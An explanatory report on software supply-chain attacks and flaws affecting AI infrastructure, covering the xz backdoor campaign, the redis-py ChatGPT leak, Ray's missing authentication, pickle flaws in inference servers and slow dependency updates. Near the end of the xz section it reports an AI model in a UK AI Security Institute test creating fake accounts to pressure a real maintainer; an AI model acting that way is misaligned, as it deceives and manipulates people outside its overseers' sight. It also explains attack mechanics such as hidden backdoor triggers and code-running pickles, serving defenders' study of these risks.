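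In April 2022 a newcomer called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Jia Tan's latest patch had not been merged. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote, although Collin had already accepted four from Jia Tan. On 19 May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for his slowness and mentioned that Jia Tan "might have a bigger role in the future".

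The pressure grew in June. On the 7th Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that his ability to care had been limited, "mostly due to longterm mental health issues". He reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". On the 21st Ens offered sympathy, added that "the community desires more", and proposed that Collin hand over maintenance of one of the two versions. By the 29th Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

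Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied the project's commits (recorded changes to its code), mailing list and GitHub activity. They counted eight new people on the mailing list during this period, six of whom were active at no other time. They found no direct link between the accounts, so the evidence for a coordinated campaign is strong but circumstantial.

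### The transfer of authority

Collin gave up control in small steps. In November 2022 he changed the address for bug reports so that they went to both him and Jia Tan. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the *repository*, the project's shared store of code and its history. In January 2023 Collin published his last release before the attack. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to 18 March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022.

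Two days after the March release, Jia Tan changed xz's settings in OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that fuzzes open-source projects, so that the bug reports went to Jia Tan. In January 2024 the project's website moved to a page that Jia Tan controlled. Collin kept sole access to his older server and its copy of the code, as he explains in a statement posted under his user name, Larhzu.

Most of Jia Tan's work was useful and dull. Przymus and Durieux classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translations than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches, answered questions and announced releases. Such work attracts little scrutiny, and it gradually made Jia Tan the project's public face.

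In June 2023 someone called Hans Jansen sent patches that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a function for the computer's processor when a program starts. Collin merged the first patches and reworked the last himself. The contribution is still hard to judge, because the feature it used, called ifunc, is a legitimate way to gain speed but also gave the backdoor a way to run early.

### How the attacker hid the backdoor

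A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The one in xz had two main parts, and neither worked without the other.

The larger part was in the repository, disguised as test data. A compression library needs odd and damaged files to test that it handles them properly. These files are binary, so a person cannot read them as text. Since long before Jia Tan arrived, the folder's description had said that many of the files were made by hand and had no source code, so nobody was likely to examine a few more.

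The smaller part, the trigger, was only in the release archives. Maintainers publish these compressed files, often called tarballs, for each version, and distributions commonly use them to build their packages. An archive normally contains some files that aren't in the repository, because the maintainer's tools generate them to make building easier. Jia Tan altered one of these files.

When a distribution compiled xz from the archive, the altered file started a script that extracted the hidden code from the test data and inserted it into liblzma. The script did this only under certain conditions, including that the build was for a common type of processor and was producing a Debian or Red Hat-style package. So a programmer who compiled the same archive at home would normally have got a clean library, and a copy compiled for a Python package such as Pillow would probably have been clean too.

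The target was OpenSSH, the program that most Linux administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. To do this, they added the library libsystemd, which depended on liblzma, so their versions of OpenSSH also loaded Jia Tan's code. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this change, so OpenSSH on those systems did not load liblzma.

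Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check a visitor's key. Someone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the server without logging in. Nobody else could use the backdoor, which removed the risk that other attackers' break-ins would expose it.

### Five weeks in early 2024

Jia Tan added the test files on 23 February 2024 and published the first release with the trigger the next day. The backdoor then had to reach the distributions before anyone looked closely at it. Cox's timeline lists the main events.

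| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Jia Tan publishes xz 5.6.0 |
| 26 February | Debian adds it to "unstable", the edition that receives new packages first |
| 29 February | A developer proposes a change that would stop libsystemd from loading liblzma |
| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions start to show memory errors in liblzma |
| 5 March | The systemd project accepts the change; Debian moves xz 5.6.0 to "testing", which leads to its next stable edition |
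| 9 March | Jia Tan publishes xz 5.6.1, with the backdoor adjusted to avoid the errors |
| 25 March | "Hans Jansen" asks Debian to adopt 5.6.1 |
| 27 March | Debian adopts it |
| 28 March | Jia Tan asks Ubuntu to adopt it; Andres Freund alerts Debian |
| 29 March | Freund publishes a warning |

The systemd developers were only trying to reduce their dependencies, but their change would have cut the backdoor's route into OpenSSH. Cox quotes speculation that news of the change made the attacker hurry, which is plausible, though the attacker's preparations were already far along.

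Jia Tan handled the memory errors with some skill. On 8 March, Jia Tan made a supposed fix that had nothing to do with the real cause. The next day, Jia Tan replaced two of the disguised test files and gave a reason that no outsider could check, which was that the originals contained random data from a local machine, whereas the new ones could be reproduced.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on a Debian unstable machine were using a surprising amount of processor time. He had also seen memory errors connected with liblzma. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 with the old one. The extra half-second came largely from the backdoor searching the program's memory for the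 function it was designed to replace.

Freund at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then realized that the problem came from the xz project. "Given the apparent upstream involvement I have not reported an upstream bug," he wrote. He instead told Debian and then a private mailing list for distributions, and published his findings a day after his first alert. The usual embargo of weeks or months would have given Jia Tan time to react.

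In March 2024, Collin and Jia Tan were revising the project's policy for security reports, including how long such embargoes should last. Collin favoured 21 to 30 days, but Jia Tan wanted to keep 90, according to Collin's later review of Jia Tan's commits on the project's site, Tukaani. Ninety days is a common deadline, so the preference proves nothing by itself, but it would have suited an attacker who received the reports.

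### How close it came

The backdoored versions had reached Debian unstable and testing, Fedora Rawhide (Fedora's development edition) and the beta of Fedora 40. Mostly developers and testers use these releases. According to Red Hat, the attack affected a very limited set of systems, and there was no evidence of further tampering on them. The company still had the operating system reinstalled on its own machines that ran the affected Fedora versions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

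The Intercept (2024) described Freund's discovery as averting a "large-scale security catastrophe". That fairly describes the stakes, but it is less clear how near the catastrophe was. Przymus and Durieux think Jia Tan timed the attack for Red Hat's commercial edition 9.4, due at the end of April, and for a coming Debian update, but stable editions seldom adopt a new version of a basic library so late. The direct evidence points to Fedora 40 and Ubuntu, since Jia Tan emailed a Fedora packager in late February and wrote to Ubuntu on the day Freund raised the alarm. If either had shipped the backdoor in a finished edition, many ordinary servers would have received it within weeks.

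None of these accounts names an AI lab as a victim of event-stream or xz. But labs run Linux servers, and the xz backdoor would have worked the same way on theirs.

### Going back to an older version

The first repair was quick because users could return to earlier code. Debian withdrew 5.6.1 on 28 March. Its update tools install a package only if its version number is higher than the installed one, so Debian had to release the old code as "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". It later paused package building while it reinstalled its build machines, in case the malicious code had affected them.

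The older version, 5.4.5, was not obviously safe either. If Cox is right that Jia Tan took over releases with 5.4.2, Jia Tan also released 5.4.5, and distributions had to choose between a release with a known backdoor and one from the same attacker in which nobody had yet found anything.

Collin could not help immediately because GitHub had suspended his account along with Jia Tan's. GitHub restored Collin's account on 2 April. He then went through Jia Tan's commits month by month and published a first version of his notes in mid-April. He published the finished version on 29 May, two months after Freund's warning, along with new, clean releases. He found eight commits that added the backdoor's files and one that sabotaged a security feature. He judged the rest harmless, apart from ordinary bugs and a few changes he disliked. The older release lines were clean.

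### What a reader of the repository would have seen

xz's source code was public throughout the attack, and many people now take the case as an argument for more auditing. Whether an audit would have found the backdoor depends on what the auditor examined.

Collin points out that the trigger was never in the repository, and that the disguised test files, which were, are harmless without it. A lab that had audited the repository line by line could have honestly reported that it contained no working backdoor, and might then have installed a distribution's package that contained one.

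Freund noted as a possible clue that version 5.6.0 did not seem to use the new files in any test. Collin's review weakens this clue, because the project's test script automatically tries every file in the folder, so adding a file creates a test. An auditor would have had to ask how Jia Tan made the files and demand a program that produced them. Collin has since left open the possibility of adding replacement files that come with such a program. Requiring one is sensible for new test data, though few projects could do so for all the test data they already have.

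Przymus and Durieux counted only eight malicious commits among the 1,020 they collected, a rarity that also made an auditor's job harder. Even knowing who the attacker was, they thought the suspicious patterns in Jia Tan's work looked much like those of a skilled and enthusiastic volunteer.

### Builds and archives

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If an attacker breaks into a distribution's build machine and inserts malicious code, independent builders will notice that their files differ. This method confirms that a program matches its source, but it doesn't show whether the source itself is malicious.

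Debian compiled xz from Jia Tan's archive. Independent builders who started from that archive and followed Debian's procedure would all have produced the same backdoored library. Reproducible builds would have revealed a difference only if one group had built from the archive and another from the repository, both under conditions in which the trigger worked.

Comparing the archive with the repository was a more promising check, because it would have shown an extra file immediately. But a legitimate xz archive also contained many extra files. Collin explains that the build tools normally add this file and several others, so it was right to leave it out of the repository. Freund found that the version in the archive contained a line absent from the official copy distributed with those tools. A check that compared each generated file with its official original would therefore have caught the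 trigger without requiring any understanding of the backdoor.

The simplest response is to stop using hand-made archives. GitHub's automatic downloads contain only what is in the repository, and those for xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 did not include the trigger. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund raised the alarm, and the operating system Haiku did something similar two days later. Volunteers also wrote backseat-signed, a tool that traces a distribution's source code back to the project that published it. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) cites it as one of the technical controls that followed the attack.

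A different defence restricts what each stage of a build may read. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) observes that compiling a library should not require its test files. If the build system had blocked access to those files during compilation, the trigger could not have reached the hidden code, and liblzma would have been built without the backdoor. An attacker who knew of the restriction would presumably have hidden the code somewhere else, but reviewers are more likely to examine files that the compiler has to read.

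### Automated detection

Researchers have recently tried to find backdoors by watching what software does, which avoids the problem of unreadable files. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, present a tool called Lily that compares two versions of a program. It works in four steps:

1. Lily runs the new version on a collection of earlier test inputs and records which kinds of request each run makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. These records define normal behaviour.
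2. It feeds the new version large numbers of generated inputs for ten minutes.
3. If an input causes an abnormal combination of requests, Lily tries the same input on the old version.
4. If the old version does not react in the same way, Lily raises an alarm and points to the changed lines responsible.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 popular projects, using 432 safe and 13 backdoored commits, and 50 safe and 50 backdoored releases. It caught 90% of the backdoored commits and 83% of the backdoored releases on average. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe commits and 4.3% of the safe releases. They conclude that Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, two on file-transfer servers in 2010 and 2011 and one on PHP in 2021.

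They discuss xz but do not include it among the three. It would have been a hard case because the backdoor became active inside OpenSSH, where a test of xz alone would not have reached it. A generated input is also unlikely to match a message made with the attacker's secret key.

AI models can also read compiled programs. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, had models describe each function that differed between two compiled versions of a program and rate how sensitive it was, based for example on whether it opened network connections or read passwords. The models then judged from the highest-rated functions whether the update was malicious.

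For their main test, the researchers inserted three kinds of malware into six open-source programs. With GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the best setting caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The share caught ranged from 41% in the archiving tool tar to 75% in the compression tool gzip. Newer models would probably do better. The method also identified the injected functions in xz without the source code or the test files, which is encouraging. But xz had been famous for more than a year, so a model might have learned about it in training.

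The 98% is also less reassuring because the test had three malicious updates for every clean one, whereas almost all real updates are clean. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about four of the 98 clean updates, which is close to Lily's false alarm rate for releases. If a distribution checked 10,000 releases and one had a backdoor, Lily's rates would mean about 430 false alarms and an 83% chance of catching the backdoor. This might still be worthwhile, because Lily narrowed each alarm to fewer than a dozen lines even in very large updates, but someone would have to read those lines as carefully each time as the first.

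Other researchers look for suspicious people instead of suspicious code. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) divides the xz attack into stages, from legitimate contributions through growing control to the backdoor, and looks for social and technical warning signs in each. It credits Jia Tan with more than 500 patches across several projects. *Beneath the Mask* examines whether contribution records could expose similar personas elsewhere, and found no earlier attempt to automate this. Such a detector could show a project which contributors to check more carefully, but it would also put honest newcomers, whom small projects need, under suspicion.

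### The deniable bug

The xz backdoor was elaborate, and its size helped to expose it. A trusted maintainer can also weaken a program by deliberately introducing a small mistake, as Jia Tan did at least once.

The xz command can use Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do, to limit the damage from a flaw in xz. During the build, a tiny test program checks whether the system supports Landlock. In late February 2024, Jia Tan added a stray dot that stopped the test program from compiling, so the build always treated Landlock as unavailable and left the protection out.

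This change was visible in the public repository, which listed Collin as the committer. Cox thought Collin had probably missed the dot, and Collin's later review found no sign that anyone had forged his name. Collin repaired the line on 30 March, and Velvindron (2024), a participant in the public discussion of the backdoor, pointed out the sabotage the next day. By then people were examining Jia Tan's work for malice, but a month earlier a reviewer who noticed the dot would have had good reason to treat it as a typing error.

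Lily would probably have missed it as well, because the tool treats the new version's own behaviour as normal. When a change removes a protection from every run, no single run looks unusual.

Even a later investigation may not establish whether a change was malicious, as the ifunc patches show. In 2025, Przymus and Durieux still could not say whether the patches were part of the attack or a real improvement. Hans Jansen's return to promote the backdoored version suggests they were part of the attack. Collin removed the feature without resolving the question.

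Auditing still has some value against a saboteur, because a reviewer who finds a dangerous mistake can correct it in their own copy without knowing whether it was deliberate. But planted mistakes are likely to be about as hard to find as accidental ones, which lasted about four years on average in the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. A saboteur who is also the maintainer can accept the reviewer's report, fix the flaw and plant another.

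### The warning of April 2024

On 15 April 2024, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the security of open-source software generally, announced that xz might not be an isolated case. Their leaders, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, described the incidents in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*.

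The OpenJS Foundation had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders urged it to update one of its popular projects to "address any critical vulnerabilities", but named none. They wanted to become maintainers despite having done little for the project. The foundation gave them no access. Its staff then saw a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and reported it to those projects' leaders and to the US government's cybersecurity agency.

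The alert calls the first case a credible takeover attempt but gives no evidence that the people behind the xz backdoor were involved. The approach was much cruder than Jia Tan's, since the senders asked for authority before they had earned any. A foundation with staff and written rules could easily refuse, but Collin had neither, and Jia Tan had been sending him useful work for months before the complaints began.

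Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs, including unknown people who vouch for one another, binary files in proposed changes, and urgency that pushes a maintainer to skip a review. They also tell maintainers to take notice if an exchange leaves them feeling inadequate. Among other precautions, they recommend that a second developer review every change, even a maintainer's, but xz had only two maintainers, and one of them was the attacker. They admit their advice won't stop a persistent attacker.

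Such campaigns may also become easier to run. Przymus and Durieux expected that language models could help an attacker build a reputation, because much of Jia Tan's work was translations and small corrections. In July 2026, an AI model in a test by the UK AI Security Institute created fake accounts to pressure a real maintainer.

### Who Jia Tan was

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. Freund considered whether someone had broken into an honest developer's computer, but thought this less likely because the developer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over weeks.

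Fortune (2024) wrote in April that the attack was "probably a state-sponsored operation". The attacker's patience, the use of supporting accounts and the lack of any obvious way to make money all support that view. But this evidence doesn't link the attack to a particular state, and a well-organized criminal group could also have made money by selling access to servers.

Amateur investigators hoped that time zones would help identify Jia Tan, since each commit records the local time of the computer that made it. Alejandro Colomar, a Linux developer, noticed that a few of Jia Tan's commits carried Eastern European time zones and suggested that Jia Tan had visited an intelligence agency there. In the mailing list thread *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Hess (2024) objected that Collin had processed many of these commits, which could have changed the recorded times. Three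 days later, Bachmeyer (2024) quoted Colomar's admission that he had made a mistake and that the recent examples apparently came from Jia Tan reorganizing Collin's work.

Collin's review supports the more mundane explanation. Jia Tan had put one commit with a suspicious-looking time zone in Collin's name, by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work. Commit times are also easy to falsify, so even a consistent pattern would be weak evidence. In August 2025, *Beneath the Mask* still described the attacker only as a persona, whose activity probably extended well beyond xz and the JiaT75 account.

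## Flaws in the open-source packages AI is built with, 2022 to 2026

Most flaws in the packages that AI developers use are accidental, unlike the backdoor that Jia Tan planted in XZ Utils. One flaw, in the Python library redis-py, exposed OpenAI customers' data. Later flaws affect Ray, vLLM, PyTorch and similar packages that frontier labs use or probably use, but the link to any particular lab is mostly inferred.

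### ChatGPT and redis-py

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, published the same week, traces the leak to redis-py. Python programs use this library to connect to Redis, an open-source store for data they need quickly.

OpenAI kept user information in Redis so that its servers didn't have to query the main database for every request. To save time, redis-py keeps a pool of open connections and reuses them. Requests go out over a connection in order, and the answers come back in the same order. The bug appeared when a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment:

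1. The server asks for Alice's data.
2. It cancels the request before reading the answer.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with Alice's answer still waiting in it.
4. The server uses the same connection to ask for Bob's data, and reads Alice's answer.

Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type and caused an error. Sometimes it was the right type, and the server accepted it as Bob's. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI accidentally made a change to its own server that caused a spike in cancellations, and these mix-ups became more frequent.

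Over the next nine hours, the bug may have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. OpenAI did not say how many people that was. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card, but never a full card number. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached a stranger, because another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours. It thought earlier leaks were possible but had not confirmed any.

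OpenAI wrote a patch and sent it to the Redis maintainers as soon as it had identified the bug. The maintainers, whom OpenAI called "fantastic collaborators", released a fix within days. OpenAI also added a check to its own servers to confirm that any data from Redis belonged to the person requesting it.

That extra check proved sensible, because the first official fix was incomplete. selfboot.cn (2023), a programmer's blog, describes a repair that took several attempts. In a comment under flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation*, a developer reported that the problem still occurred in redis-py 4.5.3 and asked the project to reopen the ticket. The developer thought the problem was a general form of a fault that an earlier ticket had described for a smaller group of commands.

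The case still shows that a lab can sometimes get a flaw fixed upstream quickly. OpenAI could see the symptoms on its own service, its engineers could find the cause, and the maintainers wanted its patch. No attacker was involved, so working on the fix in public did little harm. Other users of redis-py depended on the maintainers and had to wait for a complete fix.

### Ray and its missing password

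Ray runs Python programs across many machines. Anyscale, Nishihara's company, develops it, and the PyTorch Foundation now hosts the project, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*. A user sends Ray a piece of code, called a "job", and Ray runs it on a group of machines called a cluster.

In 2023, Ray ran jobs from anyone who could reach it over the network, without requiring a password. The security company Bishop Fox reported that an attacker could submit and delete jobs, read sensitive information and take over every machine in the cluster. On a typical cloud installation, the attacker might also obtain the credentials the machines use to access other cloud services. The missing authentication received the number CVE-2023-48022 on 28 November 2023.

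Anyscale replied two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). The company reported that it had fixed four of the five flaws, but it refused to treat the missing authentication as "a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray exists to run other people's code, so anyone with legitimate access can already do everything that Bishop Fox described. Anyscale expected users to put the whole cluster inside a protected network, and feared that a built-in password would give them false confidence and lead them to neglect that protection. But it conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

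Anyscale described its design accurately, but many users did not follow its advice. Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, saw attackers exploiting the flaw in late 2023. In March 2024 it made the attacks public under the name ShadowRay. The attackers were using thousands of exposed servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes another campaign, by different attackers, that may have begun in September 2024. These attackers mostly used Ray's own features. They sent out small jobs that made any receiving server contact a site they controlled, so the attackers could learn which servers would run their code. Further jobs counted the processors in a cluster and then used Ray's scheduler to start a mining program on every machine. The attackers limited processor use to about 60% to avoid notice, and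 shut down rival miners they found.

Code-hosting sites also had trouble stopping the campaign. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, but by 10 November they were distributing their programs through GitHub. When their GitHub repository was taken down on 17 November, they opened another the same day. In January 2026, Toyama (2026) of TXOne Networks, another security company, reported in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* that several groups were now exploiting the flaw, including established operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

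Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. They confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract attackers.

### Ray since late 2025

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added the promised authentication. A cluster could now require a token, a shared secret that every machine and user must present, but users had to turn this on themselves. VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVE numbers, recorded the unsafe default as a new flaw. According to *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the CVE programme rejected the new entry because the default was not a valid vulnerability under Ray's own security model and because the entry conflicted with the one from 2023.

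In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, still listed the flaw as disputed. A security scanner can therefore alert a company to the flaw without being able to identify a version that fixes it.

Ray's developers have accepted narrower reports, including two in which the attacker works through a web browser.

| Record | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
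| CVE-2023-48022 | Ray runs jobs from anyone who can reach it | Disputed |
| CVE-2025-34351 | Authentication is off by default in Ray 2.52.0 | Rejected |
| CVE-2025-62593 | A web page can run commands on a developer's machine | Fixed in 2.52.0 |
| PYSEC-2026-2271 | A web page, or someone on the same network, can delete jobs or shut down model serving | Accepted; affects versions up to 2.53.0 |

CVE-2025-62593 is a good test of Anyscale's original argument, because the attack could work even when the developer ran Ray on a laptop that outsiders couldn't reach directly. Ray tried to keep web pages out by refusing any request labeled as coming from a browser, but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that label. An attacker could combine this with *DNS rebinding*, which makes the browser treat the attacker's site as the developer's own machine. The attack only required the developer to visit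 a malicious page or load a malicious advertisement.

Writing for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) acknowledges in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that an authentication token would have stopped this kind of attack, since a web page cannot read or guess it. A protected network alone did not stop it, because the developer's browser was already inside the network. The episode supports the critics' case for authentication within Ray as well as around it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes a related weakness in which Ray blocked web pages from adding or changing things but not from deleting them.

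Users were slow to install the fix for CVE-2025-62593 even though nobody disputed the flaw. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) put its severity at 9.4 out of 10. The fix came out in Ray 2.52.0. On 17 August 2026, 264 days after that release, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to be using. CISA gave federal agencies three days to act.

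Two days after the listing, Saglam wrote that authentication was still optional but that Anyscale was working to make it the default. Under the schedule now in Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns authentication on by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Even in 2.59, a common command for starting a cluster only prints a warning if no token exists. Users can also turn authentication off, and an eavesdropper can copy a token sent over the network unencrypted.

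Ray's users had no authentication by default for more than two and a half years after Bishop Fox's report. But any user could close their cluster to outsiders from the first day, as Anyscale had always recommended. The dispute most harmed users who had never heard of it and assumed the default settings were safe.

Lockwood noted that OpenAI used Ray for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but this does not mean that outsiders could reach its clusters. A lab with a competent network team would have blocked outside access to them. Developers' laptops are harder to isolate, so the browser attack is probably more relevant to a lab.

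### Data that can run code

Serialization turns an object in a program, such as a table of settings or a trained model, into a sequence of bytes that the program can save or send to another machine. *Deserialization* rebuilds the object from those bytes.

Python's built-in format for saving objects is called pickle. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to almost any function that Python can find. An attacker can therefore write a pickle that runs commands of their choice on any computer that loads it. This is dangerous when a program loads pickles that strangers can supply, but not when it loads only pickles it made itself.

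Pickles (serialized Python objects) commonly enter AI software in two ways. Inference servers split large models across several machines, which constantly exchange messages that can contain pickles. Developers also share trained models as files, many of which contain pickles.

### One pattern in six inference servers

In 2024, researchers at Oligo examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. The software received messages from other programs using recv_pyobj, a function in the ZeroMQ library that unpickles each message as soon as it arrives. Llama Stack did not check who had sent the message, so anyone who could connect could run code on the server.

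The team then found almost the same code in other inference servers. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) attributes this to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular open-source server, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server had borrowed from vLLM and SGLang.

Each project had to make its own repair, and they chose different ones.

| Software | Developer | Date of fix | Repair |
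|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | vLLM's maintainers | May 2025 | Made a newer engine, without the flaw, the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | May 2025 | Required a secret key to authenticate messages |
| Max Server | Modular | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | SGLang's maintainers | None complete by November 2025 | Incomplete fixes |
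| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | None by November 2025 | None |

When Lumelsky published these results, Meta's users had had a fix for 13 months, while SGLang's users were still waiting for a complete one. The open flaws in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no CVE numbers. In principle, a lab could replace the unsafe function in its own copy or block outside connections to the messaging port.

Lumelsky's team found the pattern in Meta's code first, but the copying he documents is from vLLM to SGLang, and from both to Modular. His evidence therefore does not fully support The Hacker News (2025), which described Meta's flaw as the root cause of the others. Meta and vLLM may well have started using the same convenient function independently, since its documentation rarely warned about the danger.

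Lumelsky also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. He did not determine how many of these unpickled the data they received, and ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI. His company sells a product that detects this kind of attack.

Meta had the flaw in software it published, so it could fix it without asking anyone. SGLang's list of adopters includes xAI, but this doesn't show which version xAI ran or whether its servers accepted messages from outside. Mistral runs upstream vLLM and could get the new engine through an ordinary update. DeepSeek's fork of vLLM would not get upstream fixes automatically, so its engineers would have had to search their own code for the pattern.

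### The same mistake in different code

Projects can also share a flaw without having copied each other. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 251 public flaws from 18 AI projects and grouped the 232 with enough technical detail. Nine flaws, in five projects, came from loading model files unsafely. Another 11, in seven projects, let an attacker choose a web address for the server to visit, which can give the attacker access to internal systems they cannot reach directly.

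Attackers do use flaws of the latter kind. In August 2026, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were stealing passwords and other secrets through a critical flaw in MLflow, a tool developers use to track machine-learning experiments.

Dong and colleagues give LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for adapting existing models, as an example of unsafe loading. A user can name an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model, and the tool fetches and loads it. If the adapter comes from an attacker, it can run code on the machine. They found the same problem in ms-swift, a similar tool, but ms-swift inserts the adapter's location into a command that starts a separate program, which eventually loads the file. A search for copied code or a tool that follows direct calls between functions would miss the connection.

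To find such cases, the researchers built InfraScope, which gives AI models a description of a known flaw and has them look for an equivalent in another project. They tested it on 20 projects, using eight known flaws as starting points. InfraScope made 31 reports, 24 of them correct. On the same task, Claude Code made 25 correct reports and 39 false ones, and processed more than seven times as much text. InfraScope still missed 45 of the 69 real flaws in the test set, mainly because it looked for close equivalents of the known flaw, whereas Claude Code searched more loosely for flaws of the same general type. The researchers had also limited how long InfraScope could search each project.

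The results help defenders, but they also show a weakness in disclosing flaws one project at a time. When LLaMA-Factory publishes a fix, it shows attackers what to look for in ms-swift. InfraScope started from that one LLaMA-Factory flaw and found related problems in ms-swift, BentoML and Megatron-Bridge. LLaMA-Factory's maintainers couldn't have fixed any of those problems. A lab that runs several such tools would have to check each one after every disclosure, or ask its maintainers to do it.

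### Loading a model in PyTorch

Both LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift ended up calling torch.load, the function PyTorch uses to read saved models. The function itself also had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious weights file run code even when developers loaded it in a way they had thought safe. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* that all PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 were vulnerable.

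A developer who followed the usual advice and chose the supposedly safe method was therefore still at risk. Only PyTorch's maintainers could publish an official fix, but in the meantime users could avoid the danger by refusing model files from people they didn't trust. DeepSeek, which trains with PyTorch, probably ran a vulnerable version at some point, but that alone would not have given an attacker access. A lab mostly loads models it trained itself, and the risk is greater for employees who download other people's models to test them.

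### How long AI projects take

Liu and colleagues also measured delays across AI software more generally. They identified the 482 Python packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects, including StarCoder, ChatGLM and Qwen. They then collected 890 known flaws in those packages from the vulnerability database Snyk.

The median flaw was disclosed 56.2 months after the first affected release. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI packages received less scrutiny, which may be true, but the result depends heavily on the history of a few large projects. Three packages account for 71% of the flaws. Two of them, Django and Ansible, are general tools for building websites and managing servers. The third, Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow, accounted for 200 of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021.

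The packages' maintainers usually fixed known flaws fairly quickly. They had fixed 68.9% before disclosure and fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws. The remaining 3.1%, which tended to be in less popular packages, were never fixed. There is little sign that fixes have become faster since, as the review *SoK* (2026) found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix across the software it examined.

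The language-model projects then took a median of 11 days to adopt a corrected version, compared with 151 days for direct users of Java packages in *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*. The 11-day median covers only 79 updates and excludes projects that never updated. Just nine of the 52 projects had accepted any change that dealt with a security flaw, and the most popular projects had made most of these changes. The slowest recorded update took 502 days.

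Of the 33 projects that had a list of required packages, 25 allowed at least one package version with a known flaw. Some lists pin a package to an exact version, while others accept a range. About 20% of the pinned versions were vulnerable, and about 28% of the ranges included a vulnerable version. The figure for ranges probably overstates the danger, because an installer normally picks the newest version in the range, which may already contain the fix.

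A project that pins a version of a package keeps that version's flaws until somebody edits the dependency list. StarCoder, for example, pinned a vulnerable version of transformers, a widely used library for running language models. These projects could often have gotten an upstream fix by changing one line. But pinning also has a benefit that these figures don't measure. It would have kept out hijacked releases such as the malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for calling models from different companies.

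## Hijacked packages reach AI labs, 2025 and 2026

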